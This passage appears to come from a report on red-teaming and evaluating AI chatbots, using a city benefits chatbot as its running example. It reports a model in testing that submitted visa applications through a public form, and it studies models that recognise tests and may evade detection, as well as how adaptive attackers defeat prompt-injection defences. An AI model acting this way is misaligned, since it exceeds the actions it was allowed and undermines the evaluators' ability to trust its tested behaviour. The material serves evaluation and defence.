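Graders make mistakes in both directions, and for a rare flaw the false alarms do more to distort the rate. Suppose specialists recheck a sample of the city's answers about benefit rules. They find that the graders wrongly marked 5% of the acceptable answers as false (false positives) and missed 10% of the false ones (false negatives). The observed rate is then a mixture:

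observed rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

With an observed rate of 8%, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. About 35 of the 1,000 answers were false. The graders caught 32 of them but also flagged 48 of the 965 acceptable answers, so three in five of the reported failures would be false alarms.

The corrected rate is sensitive to the graders' error rates. If they wrongly flagged 4% of acceptable answers, the true rate would be 4.7%, and if they flagged 6%, it would be 2.4%. The corrected rate can also conflict with the log. If the benefits office confirms that all 46 answers with the outdated income limit would mislead the claimant in the question, those answers alone put the rate at 4.6%, so the estimated false positive rate of 5% must be too high for this set of answers. Rechecking all 80 flagged answers by hand would be better than relying on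 the formula. The city would then need to estimate only how many false answers the graders missed among the other 920.

When a test finds no successful attacks, the main concern is that the grader missed some. Timm and colleagues had people check 600 of their automated grader's decisions and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If the program that looked for leaked addresses missed the same share, the city's upper bound would rise from 0.3% to about 0.4%. The increase is small, but the calculation assumes that the grader's error rate is known for the system under test. The human checkers confirmed no jailbreaks among the 200 answers they checked from older Claude and GPT models. This fits with those models being hard to break, but it also means that the grader's miss rate for them is unknown.

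A grader's errors can make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true failure rate of 50% and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. The grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good answers, which gives a measured failure rate of 46%. For the second system, it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 30% of the good answers, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

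The choice of grader can also reverse a ranking of models. In an earlier jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a grader that followed fixed rules counted 24% of attacks on Claude Haiku as successful and 40% of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT graded the attacks, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A buyer using these rates to pick the safer model would have chosen Haiku under the first grader and Sonnet under the second.

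A high success rate may be the result of poorly chosen questions. One widely cited set of "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Yet the set's creators had reported that attacks on two of OpenAI's models succeeded most often in the political category.

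Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only like quantities, check that a compliant answer to each question would be a failure, and report the grader's errors separately for each system and attack method. A team that only wants examples of bad behaviour doesn't need these steps, but they are essential when a regulator ranks products or a buyer sets a maximum rate in a contract, because a vendor can then improve its score by changing how failures are counted.

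### Attackers who adapt

Testing every product with the same attacks makes comparisons fairer, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

The gap is not always that large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The gap presumably depends on how hard the attackers work, so a buyer has no standard factor for adjusting a result from fixed attacks.

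A few defences hold against attackers who adapt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

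Dividing 3 by 15,000 gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the success rate, but attempts that build on one another are not independent, so the calculation does not strictly apply. The result is good evidence that this attacker could not get past the filter, and much weaker evidence about other attackers. It also supports the city's decision to rely on a database check rather than on the model to withhold information. The same approach would not work for false statements about benefits, because a simple filter that can detect a planted secret cannot check whether an explanation of the rules is correct.

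*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive testing remains limited for defences of AI agents that browse the web. A buyer who sees a low attack success rate for such an agent should ask whether the attackers could see the results of failed attempts, change their approach and try again. Retesting a repaired system with the original list of attacks shows only whether those attacks still work.

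Failing a fixed test is more informative than passing one. FAR.AI deliberately left adaptive methods out of its leaderboard and presents the result as a minimum standard. A model that meets it may still be weak, but a model that fails lacks protections that other developers already use in their products.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A model that recognises the test may behave better because it predicts that it will be graded, or worse because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

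*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best. The researchers did not test models released later in 2026, which may well do better.

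These scores show whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not how often it suspects one unprompted or acts on the suspicion. Testers sometimes search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this gives only a minimum estimate of how often it suspects a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards, while its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A team that relied on spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness of tests was falling.

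Models may also register a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance in every model.

Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that awareness accounted for part of the model's improvement but not all of it. Other researchers have changed how often a model acts covertly by adding thoughts about being tested to its reasoning or removing them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such thoughts had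 little effect on what models did.

The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the tests. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ivanov identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Declining was probably more useful to readers than issuing a clean report with a warning, since people tend to quote the result and leave out the warning.

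After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) went further, saying it might become more worried if a future model showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the model could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing cannot settle whether this has happened, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI has accepted part of this point. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test awareness.

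The problem is probably less serious for jailbreaks, because a criminal's request for a nerve agent looks much like a red-teamer's. A model that refuses the red-teamer because it suspects a test is likely to refuse the criminal too. The problem is more serious when testers want to know what a model does on its own initiative, such as whether it deceives its user when nobody seems to be watching.

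The city's test lies in between, because its 200 invented claimants might look fake. Suppose the chatbot recognised 45.5% of the attempts as tests, the rate for Opus 4.6, and behaved perfectly in all of them. Only 545 attempts would then be informative, and the upper bound would rise from 0.3% to about 0.55%, or 275 disclosures a year. This is only an illustration, since the rate comes from a different model and different tests. The city can reduce the problem by making the invented files as untidy as real ones.

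### Measuring hours instead of rates

UK AISI's red team has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so the time an attack takes is more informative than whether it succeeds. Some safeguards have improved greatly by this measure. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) described a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads the red team, gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

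This is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaks much harder if they work at it. Davies attributes the gains to effort rather than to more intelligent models. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so a buyer can't assume that a newer or more capable model is better protected.

The improvement is also uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful content. Developers have concentrated on a few catastrophic risks, so the city can learn almost nothing from a bioweapons figure about how safe its claimants' addresses are.

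The times are rough estimates too. If seven hours comes from a single successful attack, and successes arrive at random, the average time to break the model could be from about two hours to more than eleven days of continuous work. Experts learn as they go, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but a report should still give times for several teams. It should also state what tools they used, because a new program could reduce hours of expert work to minutes. Only whoever finds the method first faces the delay, since anyone who obtains a copy can use it at once.

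Developers usually report such findings without giving a rate or a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states in its summary that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and a reader needs to know how Anthropic defines "critical", how long people searched and whether they adapted their attacks. The company also ran most of the model's evaluations itself. In June, Anthropic described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of its previous models as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That same month, another firm's warning of a loophole apparently prompted the Commerce Department's intervention.

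## Reporting findings and getting them fixed

The city's testers finish with a log of 2,000 conversations, which the officials in charge of the launch will never read. The officials need a report short enough to act on and detailed enough for a sceptic to check.

### What a usable report contains

Red-teaming has no standard report. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, count the lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards among its unresolved problems. NIST's list of things to document is a good start, but it accepts a high-level summary of the results. A fuller report on the benefits chatbot would have these entries:

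| Entry | What the city writes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version of the chatbot and its model, with filters and settings | Nobody can tell whether the public will use the same product |
| Goals and grading rules | Obtain another claimant's details; get an answer that would mislead a claimant about one of 40 rules | The vendor can argue afterwards about what counted as a failure |
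| Testers | Who they were, who paid them, what access they had and who could edit the report | Readers may mistake the vendor's own exercise for an outside one |
| Effort | 1,000 attempts per goal, 200 by people and 800 by a program that varied them | Zero leaks in 50 attempts looks the same as zero in 1,000 |
| Results | 80 false answers, 46 of them with one outdated income limit; no leaks; 14 denied requests for other people's files | Near misses disappear |
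| Uncertainty | A leak rate of up to 0.3%, or up to 6% if the attempts came from only 50 ideas; the graders' error rates | Readers take 0% and 8% as exact |
| Gaps | Nobody tried uploading letters with hidden instructions | Readers assume the chatbot resists attacks that nobody made |
| Response | An owner, a fix, a deadline and a retest result for each finding | Nobody has to do anything |

Gaps in the testing are the easiest thing to leave out of the report, because they make the test look unfinished. The attacks that worked should go in a separate annex that only a few people can read. If the testers and the city disagree about a result, the testers should be allowed to add a page that the city cannot edit.

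Developers' system cards serve a wider purpose and can be much vaguer about individual tests. Anthropic's summary statement about critical jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't state how much effort went into the testing, and readers also need to know which of the card's results came from outside testers. OpenAI's caution in its GPT-6 Astra card gives no upper limit on the uncertainty. A table of testers, hours and attempts would take half a page in either card.

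The developer's response to a finding is the most important part of the record for accountability, and the developer can publish it, as OpenAI did with its answers to the outside reviewers of gpt-oss.

### From a finding to a launch decision

The city begins with triage, sorting the findings by cause and urgency. The 46 answers with the outdated income limit all come from one old page among the city's documents. If the chatbot quoted that limit to 1,000 parents a year, and one in ten of them qualified for support but did not apply, 100 families would miss out on childcare money. The 14 denied requests have harmed nobody, but a single leaked address could get someone killed, so the engineers inspect the database check at once.

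Each finding then needs an owner. The benefits office can replace the old page, but the firm that built the chatbot has to find out why it requested other people's files. If the chatbot misreads a page that is correct, the fault may lie with the model's developer, which has no contract with the city. The three organisations can pass a finding like this among themselves and then forget it, so one named official should track it until it is fixed.

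Replacing the page is a better repair than blocking all questions about childcare. Blocking would be quickest and would eliminate false answers on that subject, but parents would get no help, so the city should also count a refusal to answer an ordinary question as a failure. An even better repair is to have ordinary software insert the current limit from a table, so that the model never has to generate the figure.

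For the retest, the city repeats the 46 original questions, but correct answers to these prove little because the vendor has seen the questions. The city also asks people who do not know how the repair works to write 300 new questions about childcare. If the chatbot gives no false answers to these, the true rate is probably below 1%, on the same assumptions as before. Because a repair in one place can cause errors in another, the city also reruns the whole test with 1,000 fresh questions. Suppose the chatbot gives 40 false answers in this test. None is about childcare, 34 are of the other kinds found earlier, and six are new errors about housing support, which the chatbot now confuses with childcare support.

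The false-answer rate has fallen from 8% to 4%. If the city set a maximum of 2% before the first test, the chatbot still fails. The city can delay the launch, restrict the chatbot to the rules it gets right, or accept the 4%, which might be reasonable if the staff on its telephone line make as many mistakes. If the city accepts the 4%, somebody other than the project's manager should sign the decision, give the reason and set a date to review it. Without a signature, the city can raise the maximum in the week before launch without anyone taking responsibility for the change.

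### How organisations lose findings

Ren and colleagues studied what happens to red-teaming findings inside organisations. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, contractors, university researchers and a product manager. They recruited participants online and through referrals, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's red-teaming experience. The study can therefore show how findings get lost but not how often, and its results may not apply to American developers.

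Eleven participants described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding could delay the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

Another participant's team attacked weather-prediction software and paused the sensors linked to it. The team also produced fake disaster reports. The managers first considered using these to promote the product on social media, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair it. Testers in this position have little power to insist on fixes. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

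Some problems are never found because the organisation tests only what a regulator checks. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing outside it. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant, because regulators were unlikely to single it out unless it was the worst.

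That attitude makes sense if a regulator punishes only the worst offender. A fixed standard would remove the advantage of being second worst, but the keyword lists show that companies may then test only for what the standard covers. A regulator could require both a fixed minimum and some open-ended testing, and ask companies how they responded to each finding as well as what they scored.

Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development. This would probably reduce the resistance, since an architectural flaw costs much less to fix in the second month than in the twelfth. The finished product would still need a test, and a manager who can order testers to stop in the last week could also do so in the second month. The city can guard against this by requiring in the contract that the testers send their report to the city's auditor and the project's manager at the same time.

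### Publication and its alternatives

Publishing a finding lets users protect themselves, lets other developers check their own systems, and embarrasses a company that has not fixed the problem. It can also show attackers what to do, and that risk varies with the finding. An outdated income limit is of no use to an attacker, so if the chatbot is already live, the city should publish the mistake immediately and contact parents who may have relied on it. A prompt that extracts a claimant's address is riskier to publish, because the former partner in the threat profile could use it the same day.

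For flaws of the second kind, security researchers usually tell the company privately and delay publication, often for the same 90 days as in the safe-harbor proposal. The deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw promptly. It helps less when no one knows how to prevent a jailbreak, because the attack may still work just as well after 90 days. The researcher could then publish the type of weakness and how often the attack worked, but withhold its wording. The organisers of the agent contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe did something similar when they released only 95 attacks, none of which worked on a closed model.

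A confidential report to a regulator suits the most dangerous findings, such as a reliable way to get a model to help make a nerve agent. The regulator can compare developers and demand a fix without alerting criminals. But this holds a developer to account only if the regulator has the staff to understand the report and the power to act on it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the regulator understood the report or acted on it.

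The usual compromise is a public summary, but a developer that writes its own can choose what to leave out. Ren and colleagues point out that companies have strong reasons not to disclose red-team results, because their reputations may suffer. A summary is more trustworthy if the testers approve it and it includes the number of serious findings still open, a figure that is almost no help to an attacker.

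All these arrangements assume that the tester knows whom to tell. If a trick works on the city's chatbot, it may also work on hundreds of other products built on the same model, and on rival models too. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues, who had earlier proposed the safe harbor for testers, make three proposals for this problem:

- Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce and sort the reports more easily.
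- Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for the people who report them.
- Shared infrastructure would pass each report to the various organisations that the flaw might affect.

The third proposal would change current practice most. Software security has had a comparable body, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, since 1988. It helps researchers and vendors deal with flaws that affect many products. However, each additional recipient of a working jailbreak could leak it. One solution would be to send the full attack only to developers that can repair their models, and a description to the other recipients. Businesses that use the models, such as the firm that built the city's chatbot, could at least switch off a risky feature while they wait for a repair.

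### The restrictions on CAISI

A government tester can make up for companies' reluctance to publish only if the government lets it publish. On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the administration carried out the executive order. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as an instruction to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models.

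The government's reasons are known only from secondhand accounts. The order called for classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Journal's headline linked the decision to growing national security concerns. When the Associated Press asked about the unit in the autumn, the White House did not answer its specific questions, according to ABC News.

On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reports (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In the PDF version of the letter, *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praises CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones and for publishing research on significant security vulnerabilities. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and they had not resumed by November. CAISI still publishes guidance, such as its November draft on measuring uplift.

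Keeping some results secret is reasonable, since a report on which model best finds holes in banking software could help thieves, but that doesn't justify stopping all reports. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect, because crash data don't help anyone cause a crash, but CAISI could avoid that problem by publishing how well a model's safeguards held up and withholding the attacks.

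The White House testing framework also remains unpublished, and the administration refused to release key documents about it despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer that gives CAISI a model may learn what the testers found, but the city deciding whether to buy a product built on that model does not.

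### Who can act from outside

The customer has the simplest power, which is to refuse to pay until the system passes a retest. The city could write this into its contract and end the contract if the vendor misses a deadline. Regulators can use the European and state laws on testing and disclosure to act for people who have no contract.

The White House can act much faster, as it showed in June when it intervened against Anthropic. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins call the intervention unprecedented, and the Brennan Center described it as chaotic.

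In October the White House told all AI companies to report and remedy security incidents immediately, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. Anthropic had just informed the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The White House called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The rule applies to incidents, so it probably does not cover a jailbreak that testers find in a sealed laboratory.

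The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can investigate AI companies without a new AI law. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can use before deciding whether to sue. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer. According to Axios, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and make executives testify.

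The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. These standards probably explain why the agency wants marketing materials together with records on safeguards. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for children after its own red team had repeatedly got it to encourage self-harm, the advertisement and the red team's records would together be strong evidence of deception.

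The FTC's demands are not accusations, and OpenAI has promised to "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC's power to get flaws fixed is also limited. The agency usually acts after harm has occurred, and a company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, so critics may question how independently the agency chooses its targets.

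An investigation like this also makes it legally riskier to put findings in writing. But a company that keeps no records would struggle to use Texas's defence for violations found through red-teaming, because it could not prove that its testers had found anything.

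## Which harms red-teaming misses and which tools catch them

Even if the city repairs its benefits chatbot and a second red team finds no leaks and few false answers, Spanish speakers could still get worse advice than English speakers. Staff could repeat the chatbot's remaining mistakes over the phone, and a claimant who lost money because of a mistake might have nowhere to appeal. Red-teaming would probably miss all of these problems, so the city also needs other tools.

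### The conditions in the Data & Society brief

In their 2023 policy brief for Data & Society, Friedler and colleagues set out when red-teaming works and when it doesn't. They drew on interviews, earlier research and their observations at DEF CON. Their two lists of conditions match up closely:

| Red-teaming works when | Red-teaming doesn't work when | Example from the city |
|---|---|---|
| The flaws are well defined, so everyone can agree that the team has found one | The outcome is complex or contested, as with "fairness" | A leaked address is plainly a failure, but people may disagree about whether advice is unfair |
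| Outsiders have access to the system and learn what the team found | The process and the system are closed to outsiders | Claimants' groups can read the report, or only the vendor can |
| It is part of a broader assessment | People treat it as a seal of approval | Officials take zero leaks in 1,000 attempts as proof that the chatbot is safe |
| The people responsible have committed plans and resources to deal with the results, including redress if the system is already live | There is no plan, money or commitment to deal with the results | The benefits office has staff to reopen old cases, or it doesn't |

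The brief makes four recommendations:

1. Use red-teaming together with other tools, including impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.
2. Give outsiders transparent access to the system.
3. State explicitly what the exercise can and cannot assess.
4. Have the staff and money to reduce harm in place before the exercise starts.

The third recommendation takes almost no effort, since a paragraph in the report is enough. The advice as a whole is still relevant. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lists unclear methods, limited expertise and participation, and contested targets among red-teaming's weaknesses.

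Singh and colleagues made a related argument using the five principles in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They think red-teaming serves only one, safe and effective systems, and cannot satisfy the other four: protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. This slightly understates red-teaming's value for privacy, because a team that gets a chatbot to reveal someone's address has found a privacy failure. But prompting cannot settle whether the chatbot should have had access to the address.

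### When people disagree about the goal

Two red-teamers trying to make a system behave unfairly can look at the same results and disagree about whether they succeeded, and collecting more results won't settle the disagreement.

Amsterdam ran into this problem when it trained a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, compares four measures of how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

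| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that seems worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the model's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Share of all applicants the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

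Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Someone who cared more about whether a flag meant the same thing for everyone would have compared the share of each group's flags that were wrong, and concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants. When the share of applications that deserve investigation differs between groups, improving a model on one measure tends to make it worse on another.

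A red team could have found people whom the model wrongly flagged, but it could not have decided which measure should count, because that is a political choice. Red-teamers can still look for examples of prejudice. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), participants from nine Asian countries in the agency's first challenge looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. Such examples prove that a model can produce a stereotype, but not that one group gets worse service overall.

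### Harms that a conversation does not show

Some harms show up only in comparisons across many users. Suppose the chatbot gives false answers to 4% of questions in English and 8% in Spanish. Each false answer on its own looks like an ordinary mistake. The city would need to ask about 550 questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A red team looking for the worst possible answers has little reason to run such a test.

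A two-week test also misses harms that develop over months. A case worker may check every answer in the first week and none by the tenth. Claimants may get used to the chatbot and stop calling the people who would have noticed that they qualified for another benefit.

Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on where the reader lives. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 prompts about public rules and services, in English and Mandarin Chinese, without naming a country. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of English responses assumed American rules and 53.3% of Chinese responses assumed China's. A correct explanation of Chinese unemployment insurance could be useless to a Mandarin speaker in an American city. The city's chatbot is less likely to make this mistake because it searches local documents, but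 a grader who checked only whether the answer was true somewhere would miss the mistake.

Finally, testing does not compensate people who have already been harmed. Correcting the outdated income limit does not help a mother who has already decided not to apply for childcare support because of it. Somebody still has to find her, reopen her case and pay her.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger failure in Michigan. A model the state deployed in 2013 led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 people who had claimed unemployment benefits, and some faced fines as high as $100,000. Good testing might have prevented many of these accusations, but once the state had made them, people needed a way to appeal and get their money back.

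### Tools to use before launch

In an impact assessment, a reviewer can ask whether the city plans to cut its telephone service once the chatbot is running and who will hear appeals, which red-teamers would not learn by attacking the chatbot.

An impact assessment's main weakness is that it relies on predictions. Amsterdam's first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. The Dutch government's algorithm register then listed equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach, citing the city's bias analysis.

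Despite careful analysis of old cases, the bias returned in the opposite direction during a live pilot from June to August 2023. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

Public consultation brings in people who don't have to accept the project's assumptions. Claimants can object to having a chatbot at all, which is outside a tester's task of trying to make it fail. At a public meeting, they may also ask for a service that is missing, such as a chatbot that supports Spanish, which a red team can't test because it doesn't exist. Rutgers reports on a study of 56 American food-benefit websites, of which 11 had a chatbot and only four had one that supported Spanish.

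In Amsterdam, citizens took part while the city was developing the model. The site openresearch.amsterdam, which publishes research on the city, describes their role as crucial but adds that the developers struggled to explain the project clearly. Two political parties later requested an extra technical session before the council agreed to end the work. Consultation fails when people can't understand the proposal, when those who depend on benefits can't attend, or when officials listen but change nothing.

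Field testing matters because a city may assume its staff will catch the chatbot's mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in an experiment with 125 case workers from Los Angeles non-profits. All of them answered difficult questions about food benefits, and 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

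Without chatbot suggestions, case workers got 49% of the questions right. The most accurate chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points. But on the questions where a comparison was possible, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 18 points from a baseline of 38%. On easy questions, they cut accuracy by about two thirds.

The case workers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and the workers also ignored many correct suggestions. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since participants answered multiple-choice questions and did not write their own prompts. But it is strong evidence that having a human check the answer is not a sufficient safeguard.

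A pilot in a real workplace can reveal problems that such an experiment misses. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week trial with 61 case workers in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, but usage declined over time. The answers averaged a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade. A red team could have marked such an answer correct even if many claimants would have struggled to read it.

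Users averaged 14 prompts each, so the pilot probably produced fewer than 600 in total. That is far too few to find a leak that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

A field test without a control group can also make a tool look better than it is. Magesh and colleagues built an AI system to help Colorado staff write follow-up questions about unemployment claims. Staff rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in historical records. In a randomised trial, however, staff who used it did no better on quality or speed than staff who worked without AI in the same test environment. An agency that looked only at the ratings and the old records would have had good reason to adopt it.

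### Tools that can find problems after launch

Audits can take place before or after launch and are particularly good for comparing groups. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends asking a chatbot the same questions in different dialects and comparing the quality of the answers. The city could do this with English and Spanish. It would need people who read both languages well to grade the answers, because AI graders may not be reliable enough. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), AI and human graders disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages tested.

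Auditors can sometimes work without the developer's help. The Open Data Institute and its partners checked AI models' answers to more than 22,000 synthetic questions against official British government guidance. Without any attempt to trick it, one model wrongly told a person caring for an orphaned child that only the guardian of a child who had died could get Guardian's Allowance.

Audits achieve little if companies can avoid them. Since July 2023, New York City has required a bias audit of AI tools that employers use to screen candidates. In December 2025, the state comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

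RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from a compliance site, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city agency had found one. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. An employer that skipped the required audit was therefore harder to catch if it also broke the disclosure rule.

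Monitoring after release can catch failures that did not exist during red-teaming, such as an answer that becomes false when a benefit rule changes. Models change quickly too. In June 2026 the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* answered 71.7% of questions about food benefits correctly, and scores have since risen so much that Vals AI has retired the benchmark. But an update can also make a model worse at a particular task.

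The city could review a random sample of the chatbot's conversations. Magesh and colleagues explain that federal and state teams already do this every quarter with decisions about who is eligible for unemployment benefits. A random sample would let the city estimate the current rate of false answers, which it cannot do from complaints. But a log shows only what happened in the chat. If a mother reads the wrong income limit, thanks the chatbot and never applies, the log won't show that she lost money. Keeping more data might help the city find her, but it would also increase the amount of data that could leak.

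Incident reporting can reveal failures that no tester imagined, but it depends on someone noticing the problem and reporting it. Anthropic's October 2026 report about its model's visa applications, for example, came five months after the first application. Claimants who receive a wrong income limit may never realise there is anything to report. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, since a city with an easy complaint form will probably receive more reports than a city that hides its form.

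Liability is the only one of these tools that can force a developer or an agency to compensate people. A lawsuit can also make internal records public. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) uses call-centre data from *Holmes v. Knodell*, a case about access to food benefits in Missouri. The state agency had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waiting times below two minutes. The paper's model suggests that without extra staff, the agency would have to shorten each call by 75% or require people to renew their benefits less often.

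The case concerned telephones, not AI, but it matters for any chatbot that tells people to call if they disagree with an answer, because people cannot use their right to appeal if nobody picks up.

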